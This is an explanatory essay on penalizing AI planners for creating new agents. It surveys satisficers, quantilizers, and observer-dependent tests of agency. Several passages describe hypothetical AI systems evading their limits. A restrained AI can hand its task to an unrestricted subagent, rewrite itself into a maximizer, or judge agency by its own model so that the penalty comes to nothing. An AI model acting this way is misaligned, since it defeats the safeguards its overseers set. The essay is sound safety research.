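# Whose Model Decides What Counts as an Agent When an AI System Is Penalized for Creating Agents

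## Why a mild optimizer might be charged for creating agents

An agent-creation penalty is a proposed safeguard for planners, which are AI systems that generate possible plans, predict and score their outcomes, and carry out one of the plans. The penalty lowers a plan's score in proportion to the new agents that an observer expects the plan to create. An agent here is, loosely, anything that pursues goals by adjusting what it does. The worry is that even a carefully restrained planner may delegate by setting up a second system that has none of the restraints.

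The idea comes from work on mild optimization. Theorists often model an AI system as a maximizer, which picks the plan with the highest expected utility, meaning the average score of the plan's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But the score rarely covers everything the designers care about. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, whose score ignores whether it causes a crash.

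A mild optimizer does its task well enough without searching for the most extreme solution. In LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a system told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without filling galaxies with pink cars or spending resources on the twentieth decimal place of its score. Mildness also makes the system less likely to find flaws in its other safeguards. A planner that drives its side effects as close to zero as it can is still optimizing hard, and it is likely to find any flaw in how they are measured. The same would hold for a flawed measure of agency.

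Taylor and colleagues pointed out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that many systems of the time were mild only because they were weak. Their weakness would become harder to rely on as systems improved, so mildness would have to come from the design.

### When building a maximizer is good enough

The obvious design for a mild optimizer is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that clears a threshold. The effect depends on whether the threshold applies to the outcome or to the probability of achieving it. Suppose the planner earns one point if at least one car ends up pink, and nothing for further cars. It can never be quite certain that a car is pink, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If it takes the top-ranked plan, it will still go to extremes. If the rule instead accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance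 of success, extreme effort is unnecessary but still allowed, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies.

The outcome depends on which acceptable plan the search reaches first. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would meet the requirement.

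Building a maximizer can pass in the same way. Stuart Armstrong made the argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer has a target level of expected utility: with a target of nine paperclips, it stops once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Writing U for utility and E for expectation, Armstrong's central claim is:

E[U, given an agent that maximizes U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

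A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) So if a satisficer has some complicated strategy that would reach its target, a maximizer pursuing the same U should reach it too. For a system that can rewrite its own code, becoming that maximizer may be simpler than carrying out the strategy.

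A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would turn down the nine and take the ten, raising her expectation to (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

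Other commenters were less convinced, and some of their objections are good. A satisficer already above its target gains nothing by changing. One that chooses whole strategies in advance, instead of individual moves, could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting anything. The argument also depends on how a satisficer is defined. Armstrong's would accept a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If the cap applied to the paperclips themselves and not to their expected number, the gamble would be nearly worthless. Armstrong replied to this last objection that an agent with a cap inside its utility function is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function.

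A threshold gives satisficers no reason to avoid becoming maximizers, which is a serious flaw in a safeguard. But they need not "want" to become maximizers, so the title overstates the argument. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, puts the point in terms of successors. A design is reflectively stable in some respect if a system with that design, given the choice, builds only successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer fails this test because it may approve a maximizer as well as another satisficer.

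The planner can also leave its own code unchanged and create a subagent, an agent that carries on the task for it. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong considers an AI limited to a fixed number of computer cycles. It can comply by spending those cycles creating a subagent with the same goal and no limit, after which switching off the original achieves little.

### What a quantilizer adds

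Taylor proposed a different kind of mild optimizer, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarized. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is a trusted set of plans with a probability for each. One candidate is the set of things a person might do, weighted by how likely a person is to do them. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) repeats the definition of a q-quantilizer, which ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With a thousand equally likely plans and a q of 0.01, it picks one of the ten best at random. If the plans are not equally likely, it picks from the best plans that together make up 1% of the probability, and it picks the likelier ones more often.

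This partly answers Armstrong's argument. Maximizing is an effective way to satisfice but, as MIRI noted, not necessarily to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will seldom choose that plan, however well it scores, because quantilizing makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski are more doubtful, observing in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two views are compatible because all of the protection comes from the base distribution, and the sorting rule doesn't take into account what a plan builds. If the people whose habits shaped the distribution often pass work to software that optimizes hard, plans that do this are ordinary and score well, so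 the top fraction may be full of them.

Finding a better distribution is hard. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers, because a random draw from the whole distribution has to be safe and a random draw from its top 1% has to get the task done. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. This leaves room for a safeguard that does check what a plan builds.

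### The penalty and who supplies its parts

Yudkowsky asked for something of this kind. If a plan creates new optimizers, whether in the outside world or within the planner, he wanted their optimizing power to count against the plan, so that the planner would reject it as optimizing too hard. He did not give a mechanism. In schematic form the penalty might look like this:

S(plan) = U(plan) − λ · A_M(plan)

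A_M(plan) = agency that M expects after the plan − agency that M expects if the planner does nothing

The formula is only an illustration, not a design from the literature. It leaves out how to measure agency, which is the hard part, but it shows what somebody has to provide. The planner uses S as its score, so a satisficer would apply its threshold to S, and a quantilizer would sort its base distribution by S.

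U is the value of the plan for the task. It comes from the designers, either directly or through the training that produced the planner's objective. They also choose λ, the penalty for each unit of agency. Say the planner has to organize deliveries. Drawing up the schedule itself is worth 80 points, and commissioning an unrestrained optimizer to do it is worth 95. If λ is 20 and one new agent is expected, the second plan falls to 75 and loses. If λ is 10, it scores 85 and wins, even though everyone agrees that it creates an agent. But λ can also be too high. Armstrong asks whether an employee or a corporation counts as a subagent. If so, a planner with a high enough λ will never hire anyone.

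The baseline is the world in which the planner does nothing. Without it, the planner would be penalized for every agent that was going to exist anyway. Designers have to specify what "nothing" means, for example being switched off from now on or staying idle for the length of the task, and M then has to predict what follows. Research on impact penalties, which penalize a system for any change it makes to the world, uses a similar do-nothing policy for comparison. Subtracting a baseline also gives a negative A_M, and so a bonus, to a plan that removes an existing agent. A sensible version would count only agents that the plan adds.

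M is the observer's model, which consists of the observer's predictions of the world and the explanations, variables and computing power available for making them. The observer could be a person, a separate AI model or the planner itself. In the delivery example, if λ is 20 again and the observer expects only half a unit of agency from the commissioned optimizer, the same plan now scores 85 and beats the 80-point schedule.

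Fractional amounts of agency can make sense. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) tried to grade agency by how much information a system processes. In his example, an AI that will soon be asleep programs a robot to fetch a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors. Opening one door seals the rest. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens for an announcement of the right door always succeeds. Adding a human guard allows finer distinctions. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to know where the guard stands, and an unarmed one has to talk its way past. Armstrong wanted to define the bottom of the scale by fixed actions, such as choosing a door at random, and the top by the AI controlling the robot completely. He expected the attempt to fail without some further idea.

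Someone also has to decide where the penalty begins. A thermostat holds one part of the world at a chosen temperature. Yudkowsky warned that if things like thermostats do not count, a planner could add a great deal of optimization without building a full subagent. If they do count, the planner is penalized for installing a heating system. Yudkowsky was also willing to let a mild optimizer build another equally mild one, so an observer who followed him would weight new agents by how hard they optimize. In the formula, M determines all of this.

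### Two ways for observers to disagree

The formula uses M to predict what a plan will physically lead to and to judge whether, or to what degree, a resulting system is an agent (the agency verdict). Observers can disagree about either the prediction or the verdict.

Suppose a plan installs a warehouse controller that reads stock levels and sends out forklifts. One observer expects it to do nothing else, but once running, it also rents outside computers and launches copies of itself. That observer's prediction error is visible in the activity logs, and a better model or more data could have prevented it.

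Suppose two observers forecast the controller perfectly. They agree on every forklift movement for the next ten years, and on what the controller would do if an aisle flooded or a supplier failed. One says the controller is an agent that keeps the shelves full. The other says it is a device, meaning that one can describe how its outputs depend on its inputs without mentioning goals. This verdict difference changes the result of the formula, because the first observer penalizes the plan by λ and the second doesn't penalize it at all.

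More data will not settle it. New data can favor one observer over another only where their forecasts differ, and these forecasts are the same. Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), give an account of what is left to disagree about. Any attribution of agency, they argue, rests on a frame, which consists of four prior choices, and the warehouse has room for all of them:

- The boundary. The system could be the software alone, or the software with its sensors and forklifts.
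- The causal variables. If they include the manager's stock targets, the manager may look like the source of the action.
- The principle for recognizing a goal. It may or may not admit "keep at least forty boxes on shelf twelve".
- The changes in behavior that count as adaptation. Rerouting around a blocked aisle might be adaptation, or it might just be the next line of the program.

An observer can use observations to judge how the controller fares under a given frame, but not to choose the frame. People have the same problem when interpreting each other. Garrabrant and Demski note that a toddler may look too irrational to be optimizing anything, and that the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

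*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and allows genuine agency only in the highest. If that is right, one of the two warehouse observers is mistaken, and examining the controller closely enough might show which. But the objection identifies an unwelcome consequence of frame-dependence without showing that frame-dependence is false. The proposed condition is also only necessary, so it could rule out a thermostat as an agent but could not establish that a controller in the top class is one. Someone would also still have to apply the criterion to a plan that nobody has carried out yet.

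The penalty therefore needs an M whichever side is right. This raises three questions: how the known tests for agency depend on M, what a planner can exploit when M misses something, and who M should be.

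## Why a better predictor may see a mechanism where others see an agent

Two observers can predict the same forklift movements in different ways. One reasons that the warehouse controller is trying to keep the shelves full, so it will reorder before a holiday. The other traces the controller's program line by line. If a system counts as an agent when thinking about its goals helps to predict it, the second observer has little reason to call the controller an agent. An observer that gets better at tracing mechanisms may therefore need to treat fewer systems as agents.

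### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can choose between three methods, which Dennett called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance works out the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the player would have to follow every signal through the computer. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

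From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and assumes that the computer will do what its program specifies. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the observer can no longer predict its behavior from its design and has to use physics instead.

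A player who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent. The player works out what the computer ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. In chess, this means assuming that the computer knows the position and wants checkmate, and looking for its best move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

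At that time he said openly that the classification depended on the observer, since a thing was an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. The same person could take the intentional stance toward the computer when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

Ten years later Dennett wanted to discourage that reading, because he found it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He now argued that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. A true believer is any system whose behavior can be predicted reliably and extensively by adopting the stance. Dennett was writing about belief, but his argument also covers agency, since an agent in this sense is something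 that acts on its beliefs and desires.

### The Martian and the Earthling

Another philosopher, Robert Nozick, had raised an objection. Suppose that Martians arrive who understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats. By treating Wall Street as a cloud of particles, they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without supposing that anybody believes or wants anything. It seems to follow that people are not believers from the Martians' point of view and count as believers only for observers with human limitations.

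Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone dial and how the vocal cords will vibrate. Countless other movements, even by a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that all of these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares.

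He then imagined a prediction contest. A Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone. They learn from her side of the conversation that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a huge number of interactions, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a crash. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone so badly informed could know that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

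Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling already assumes that the Earthling has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett suggested disguising the Earthling as a Martian, but he also concluded from the flaw that beings that observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance toward themselves. The Martians must therefore have the concept, even if they don't apply it to humans.

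The contest shows that the intentional stance lets us predict a great deal from very little information, but it does not show that the Martian has overlooked any event. A Martian who can calculate what the broker will do can also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialed with the other hand. By repeating this calculation for other changes, it could find every substitution that leaves the market unchanged, and so know the whole pattern without needing it to predict anything.

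### What makes a pattern real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact account of what the Martians would miss. Its example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot, which Dennett calls sending the bit map, takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly alternate between ten black and ten white, stating that rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer. As the picture gets noisier, the list of exceptions grows until the rule saves no bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

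Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, works through a small example with the string 0110111001101110. Each candidate description costs one bit for every digit in its rule and one for every digit that the rule gets wrong. (This simplifies things by treating the instruction to repeat as free.)

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for errors | Total |
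|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Give the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The second rule gives the shortest description of any in the table. Repeating 01101110 twice, a rule not in the table, gives the string exactly and takes only 8 bits. That shorter description exists even if nobody lists it, and in that sense a pattern can be there without anyone seeing it.

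Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same series and bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but puts more work into each prediction. Both can get rich, so both patterns are real. Which one is better to use depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the user can spare.

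His most useful example for agency is a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can perfectly predict how any arrangement will change. In principle, the cells could be arranged into a general-purpose computer that runs a chess program. An observer who recognizes the program can forecast what the grid will do by looking for a good chess move, while one who doesn't has to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Updating the cells is safer, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the computer. Dennett says in a footnote that physical predictions trump the others but usually require an unbearable amount of computing.

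### How much of the verdict is objective

The reply to Nozick does identify an objective fact about any system, namely which events the intentional stance would predict, how accurately and with how much work. Gładziejewski separates this fact from the observer's contribution. No observer decides how far a rule compresses the data, but an observer's aims and limits determine how much detail it can lose, how accurate it has to be and how much computation it can use. Judging whether a system is an agent requires both parts, unless an agent is simply anything that the intentional stance predicts well.

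That definition would be too generous. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, the intentional stance correctly predicts that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because the stance doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't already predict. But the stance doesn't help the Martians predict anything new about people either, so they could exclude us for the same reason.

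The idea of real patterns offers a way to repair this. "It stays put" predicts the lectern just as well as a story about its beliefs and is shorter, so any observer, however clever, can reject the story. For people, no equally short alternative predicts as well as a description of their beliefs. This resolves the lectern case, but not cases where the longer description is also more accurate.

Suppose describing the warehouse controller by its goals takes 100 bits, plus 10 bits a day to correct errors in the predictions. Describing it as a device takes 1,000 bits and needs no corrections. After 30 days, the goal description totals 400 bits and the device description 1,000. After a year, the totals are 3,750 and 1,000. Two observers can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the controller is an agent, because one is interested in a month of its behavior and the other in a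 year. The totals also leave out the computation needed to use each description, which is where the Martian and the Earthling differ most.

Dennett accepts much of this. He allows that two equally real patterns may fit one person's behavior, and that the observer then chooses between them. He also describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree on which of its actions are errors, because each thinks it is running a different program. In his view, the question of which program it is really running has no answer. The disagreement over the warehouse controller is very similar.

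Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter criterion, that a physical system really has a pattern if a short program is enough to interpret the system as having it. This would rule out many contrived interpretations, but anyone who used it for a penalty would still have to decide how short the program must be.

### Observer-made agents and agents at their own level

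*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the observer a larger part than Dennett does. It describes goal-directed behavior as taking many possible starting states to a few final ones, which lowers entropy (roughly, disorder). Its example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left, so they all end up on the left wherever they started. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that it wants to shrink. If the observer widens the boundary to include the demon, with its memory of where each molecule came from, the total entropy has not changed and the goal disappears.

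Samengo concludes that the interesting part of agency is the observer, but some attributions are still better than others. If the demon works only on weekdays, an observer who expects the gas to shrink every day will be wrong on Saturdays. Observers gain from attributing a purpose when they cannot see where the order comes from, or when the source would take too many resources to represent. This explains well why people see agents, but it is a poor way to decide what to penalize. Any local fall in entropy makes the attribution possible, so the penalty might apply even to a planner that buys a refrigerator.

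By contrast, List (2025) holds in *Can AI systems have free will?* that agency is real at its own level of description. List treats the usefulness of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, much as a driving license is evidence that somebody can drive. On this view, people remain agents even though the Martians don't need the intentional stance to predict them.

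The argument rests partly on causation. Suppose someone raises an arm to vote yes. The arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote yes. In similar circumstances, the same intention would still have raised it even if the exact brain state had been slightly different. The intention therefore explains the action better than any one brain state does. This restates the stockbroker's pattern as a causal claim, which a Martian could check by calculating what would happen in the alternative cases. The claim is the best reason to think that agency does not depend on the observer.

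List argues that a thermostat and a chess computer do not qualify as having free will, because we can explain them without treating them as agents that make choices. The chess computer follows a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next, though List concedes that the goal may still be implicit in the rule if nobody can write the rule down without referring to it. An AI system might qualify if it were too complex to explain this way in practice. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining, and the Martians could explain people this way too. In 1971 Dennett had also considered what was feasible in practice, but he was more willing to treat chess computers as agents, because there was no other manageable way to predict the best of them.

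List may be right that there is a fact about agency behind the evidence. But a penalty has to be based on the evidence, which includes how hard it is for some observer to explain a system's behavior without attributing goals to it. Realism about agency alone therefore doesn't make the penalty independent of the observer.

### Letting a strong observer report a weaker one's verdict

A footnote to Dennett's Martian story contains the most important detail for a penalty. When Dennett gave the talk in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations and so know in advance what the Earthling would predict. Dennett agreed. He said the prediction would appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board, but the Martian would still wonder how something so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence.

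The Martian could calculate the Earthling's judgments about agency in the same way. It would know that the Earthling was going to call the stockbroker an agent, and it could still regard the broker as a mechanism. It would know everything the Earthling knew, but its judgment would reflect what it needs to make its own predictions, so more data would not change its mind. The Earthling cannot work out everything the Martian would conclude.

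A planner could be in this position without a Martian's powers. In the earlier delivery example, the planner might write the unrestrained optimizer and understand the code well enough to predict it as a device, though having the code is not always enough, as the designers of chess computers found. If the penalty depended on the planner's own judgment of whether the optimizer is an agent, it would be zero, and building the optimizer would score better than simply drawing up the schedule. The penalty would also tend to shrink as the planner got better at prediction.

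But the rule could instead tell the planner to count every new agent that a particular person or fixed program would recognize. If the planner works out that this observer would call the optimizer an agent, the full penalty applies and the planner chooses another plan. The planner only has to calculate the observer's verdict correctly, even if its own model would classify the optimizer differently. This is easiest if the observer is a program that the planner can run. If the observer is a person, the planner has to predict their judgment and may get it wrong.

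Whichever observer the rule names, it also has to specify what that observer knows. An observer who relied on its own forecast might not foresee that the warehouse controller would copy itself, and the planner would then report a verdict based on that error. The rule could instead depend on whether the observer would recognize an agent after seeing the planner's forecast. The forecast would have to be in terms the observer can follow, since a Martian's list of particle positions would not help an Earthling recognize anything.

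## The Bayesian test: how the observer's explanations set the verdict

If a rule names a fixed program as its observer, that program must be able to judge from a system's behavior whether the system is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a test that does this by turning Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The test produces a probability that the system is an agent, which could serve as the amount of agency in the penalty formula.

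The observer lists possible explanations of the behavior, some that attribute goals to the system and some that don't, and compares how well the two groups predict what the system did. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation.

They illustrate the idea with three examples from Dennett. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network can play well just by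 reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at go" is a much simpler description.

### Scoring the same behavior in two ways

The test applies to a system that receives an input and produces an output at every time step. Someone must already have decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which is one of the choices in Abel and colleagues' frame.

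A device explanation is a rule that uses the history so far to give a probability for each possible next output. The observer assigns every rule d a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1. The device mixture M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that these rules give to what the system actually did:

M_d = sum over all rules d of w_d × (probability of the observed outputs under d)

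An agent explanation consists of a goal, written as a utility function u, and a model of the environment. From these the observer works out the best actions at every step. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that agents are ε-greedy, meaning that they take one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Working backward from behavior to goals is called inverse reinforcement learning. It normally produces a likely goal, but here the observer only needs the total over all the goals on the list:

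M_g = sum over all goals u of w_u × (probability of the observed outputs for an ε-greedy agent with goal u)

The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so it averages over every ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a system makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and exactly one direction is best each time. If all ten moves are best for some goal, their probability under that goal is 1/11. If only eight are, the probability is 1/4,455. Either sequence would have a probability of about one in a million if the system moved at random, so a goal can still explain an agent's moves well when the agent makes some mistakes.

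Orseau and colleagues give the two groups equal prior probabilities of one half, which cancel out in Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The probabilities of long sequences are tiny, so they are given as negative natural logarithms, measured in nats. The explanation with the lower value is better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7.

### Balloons in a gridworld

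The experiments use a grid of cells with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains rules that depend only on what is in the cell in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations and 4^24 (more than 10^14) fixed rules.

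The device mixture updates its predictions with each observation. When a situation first comes up, it gives each direction a probability of 1/4. If the triangle moves the same way the next two times, those moves get probabilities of 2/5 and then 1/2. Repeated behavior is therefore easy to explain as the behavior of a device.

The table gives results for four paths, one of them scored with two versions of the agent mixture. The last column follows from the costs.

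| Path | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Toward one balloon, then another; agents have one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | about 10^-12 |
| The same path; agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

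The triangle's direct route is fairly easy to explain as the behavior of a device, but an agent with the magenta goal explains it better by 6.85 nats, or odds of more than 900 to 1. The triangle still looks like an agent when it takes the roundabout route to the blue balloon, because the balloon is hard to reach and a system that only reacted to nearby cells would be unlikely to get there. When the triangle runs in circles, the device explanation is better by about 19 nats.

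The goal-switching path shows how much the verdict depends on the list of explanations. The triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. If agents must have one goal throughout, much of the path looks like a mistake whichever balloon the observer picks, and the observer concludes that the triangle is almost certainly a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, because people often change their minds partway. This reduces the path's negative log-probability under the agent explanation from 92.14 to 30.30 nats, and the observer now concludes from the same moves that the triangle is almost certainly an agent. For an agent that never switches, allowing switches adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, which is only 4.6 after 100 steps.

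So a better observer can find more agents or fewer, depending on which of its explanations are better. The Martian in Dennett's story had better mechanical explanations, which made goals unnecessary. An observer who learns that agents can change their minds has better goal-based explanations and can recognize agents that a simpler observer would miss.

The random path shows that the test can strongly favor one group of explanations even when neither fits. Guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than either mixture's. The test still returns a 92% chance that the system is a device, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. A penalty based on this number would be very small for a system that the observer had failed to understand, as long as the device explanations fit slightly better than the agent explanations.

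The experiments are also small. The researchers chose the triangle's moves, so the results show that the test matches their intuitions about a few paths, not that it can identify real agents. They suggest comparing its verdicts with human judgments as a next step.

### Two observers of the same path

The direct route to the magenta balloon shows how far two observers might disagree. Suppose a watcher has the gridworld's mixtures, and an engineer has the same agent explanations but has also read the program that moves the triangle. Suppose too that reading the program lowers the route's negative log probability under the engineer's device explanations to 8 nats. A single rule that predicted every move with certainty would be enough for this if its prior weight were about 1 in 3,000.

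| Observer | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) | P(agent) | Penalty if λ is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 | 19.98 |
| Engineer | 8.00 | 11.31 | 0.035 | 0.70 |

The triangle behaves the same way for both observers, and both find the goal explanation equally good, but the engineer has a better alternative. In the delivery example, commissioning an unrestrained optimizer was worth 95 points and drawing up the schedule was worth 80. If the two observers judged the optimizer as they judge the triangle, the plan to commission it would score about 75 under the watcher's verdict and about 94 under the engineer's, so it would beat the schedule only under the engineer's.

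The engineer did predict the path better as it unfolded. Counting both mixtures together, the engineer's log loss on the path was 8.66 nats and the watcher's was 12.00. But if every explanation that either observer still takes seriously predicts the same moves from now on, new moves won't change either observer's odds. Their verdicts will then continue to differ only because the two observers knew different things at the start.

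### Why watching for longer may not help

An obvious remedy is to give every observer the same complete list of devices, which Orseau and colleagues consider as an ideal case. They use Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable rule and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^-ℓ, however long it takes to run.

A complete list has an awkward consequence, because an agent is also something that a program can simulate. Suppose we write a program that reads the description of a goal, works out the best actions and returns the probabilities that the agent explanation would give. Orseau and colleagues call this an interpreter. If it is c bits long, including whatever it needs to know about the environment, then putting it in front of a goal's description produces a device that makes exactly the same predictions as the agent. If the observer also weights goals by their length, the device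 has 2^-c times the weight of the agent. This is true for every goal, so it is true for the whole mixture:

M_d ≥ 2^-c × M_g

Rearranging this gives a ceiling on the odds, and so on the probability:

M_g / M_d ≤ 2^c, so P(agent) ≤ 2^c / (2^c + 1)

This formula does not include the length of the observation. If the interpreter takes 10 bits, the probability of agency cannot exceed about 0.999, even if the observer watches a flawless agent for a century.

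How much this matters depends on c. With an interpreter of 100 bits, the ceiling is so close to 1 that it would make no difference to a penalty. But c depends on the programming language the observer uses to measure length. In a language with a built-in command for planning, the interpreter might take only one bit, and P(agent) could never exceed 2/3. The choice of language can therefore determine whether the test can recognize agents with any confidence.

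The bias in Solomonoff's prior still affects the choice between agent and device however much evidence comes in, because the interpreter makes the same predictions as the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues note that the bias quickly disappears with evidence, but this is true only of the prior's predictions, which soon become almost as good as those of the best program on the list.

The odds can also fall well below the ceiling over time, as when the warehouse controller's exact device description overtook its goal description within a year. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake on every tenth move. Under the ε-greedy explanation, these mistakes are random and add a penalty of about 0.43 nats per move. A 500-bit program that reproduces them exactly has a fixed penalty of 347 nats, so it becomes the better explanation after about 800 moves, even though the agent still has its goal.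 An observer with a complete list of devices and a crude model of agents will therefore tend to become less likely to recognize imperfect agents as agents the longer it watches them.

### Counting the time an explanation takes

The interpreter is a short program, but it may have to do an enormous amount of work. Solomonoff's prior ignores this. A speed prior takes it into account by giving less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose one in which a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to produce the data has this weight:

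2^-ℓ / t

Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit. Suppose the interpreter plans by checking every possible sequence of ten moves in four directions. There are about a million of these, so the search adds around 20 bits. The ceiling on the odds rises from 2^c to roughly 2^(c + 20), and it rises further if the planning takes more work. The observer can still redescribe an agent as a device, but the redescription now adds more bits because the calculation includes the computing effort that separated the Martian from the Earthling.

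It also lets systems count as agents too easily. An agent explanation predicts "the best action for this goal", and the test doesn't count the computation needed to find that action against the explanation. We can also redescribe a device as an agent whose goal is to behave exactly like the device. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent if the observer counts running time against devices but doesn't count planning against agents.

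They suggest counting the length of a goal twice, so that a goal of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^-2ℓ instead of 2^-ℓ. A simple 20-bit goal then counts as 40 bits, while a contrived goal that contains a copy of a 1,000-bit program counts as at least 2,000. The 1,000 or more extra bits should usually be enough to rule out the contrived goal. But the doubling would also count against an agent with complicated goals, and the test might classify such an agent as a device as a result. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example and don't derive it.

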